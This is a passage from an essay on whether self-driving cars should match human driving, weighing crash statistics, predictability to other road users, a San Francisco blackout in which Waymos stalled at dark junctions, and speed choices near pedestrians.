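All these comparisons use human driving as the benchmark, which is a poor one if the aim is to save lives. Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, writes in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026) that about 115 Americans die in crashes on an average day. Slotkin argues that people accept those deaths while expecting machines to be flawless, partly because nearly every driver believes they are better than average. Streetsblog USA criticizes the human benchmark as too low in a headline, *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026).

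Teoh and colleagues agree that beating the human crash rate doesn't make a fleet safe, because that rate includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. They still consider the average useful, since it shows what happens when software replaces the people who actually drive. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo instead wanted its own benchmark to reflect a nominally safe driver, because beating drivers at their worst would prove too little. Britain's "careful and competent" standard rests on similar reasoning.

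Even careful, sober drivers go slightly over the speed limit and squeeze past cyclists when they are late, and these dangerous habits are part of how they balance risk. The road death toll is therefore a strong argument against copying average drivers, though a weaker one against copying the best.

The case for staying close to human driving is that other road users rely on it. A driver chooses a following distance assuming that the car in front won't stop for no visible reason. A cyclist moves out round a parked van expecting the car behind to hold back. A vehicle that breaks these expectations can cause a crash even when its manoeuvre would be safe on an empty road.

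Slotkin describes a power cut in San Francisco, shortly before Christmas 2025, that put traffic lights out across a third of the city. Waymos treated the dark junctions as four-way stops, as their software required, but some also asked remote staff for confirmation. The requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and cars stood at junctions with their hazard lights flashing while human drivers honked and cut around them. Nobody was injured, and Waymo reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions. Slotkin tells the story to show how unfairly people judge machines, but the cars were also cautious in a way that other drivers didn't expect and had to work around.

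The crash data don't suggest that unexpected driving has made Waymos more dangerous overall. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymos 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven cars, though the interval runs from 65% less to 3% more. Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human-driven cars did. Odd braking by Waymos could contribute to the gap between these two reductions, but a gap would exist anyway because people are still driving the cars behind.

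The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because predictability mostly depends on whether other people can anticipate what a car will do. A car can signal early, move out gradually and avoid stopping in a live lane while still giving cyclists more room than human drivers do. Giving a cyclist an extra half a metre is unlikely to cause anyone behind to crash.

Protecting pedestrians can conflict with protecting people in other cars when an automated vehicle chooses its speed. If most drivers do 38 mph on a 30 mph street, a vehicle that keeps to the limit will tempt some of them to overtake it, while one that keeps up with the traffic will hit a pedestrian harder if it hits one. Drivers who overtake choose to take that risk, whereas the pedestrian has no say, which is a good reason to keep to the limit. But a driver who misjudges the overtaking also endangers people in oncoming cars,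 who didn't choose the risk either.
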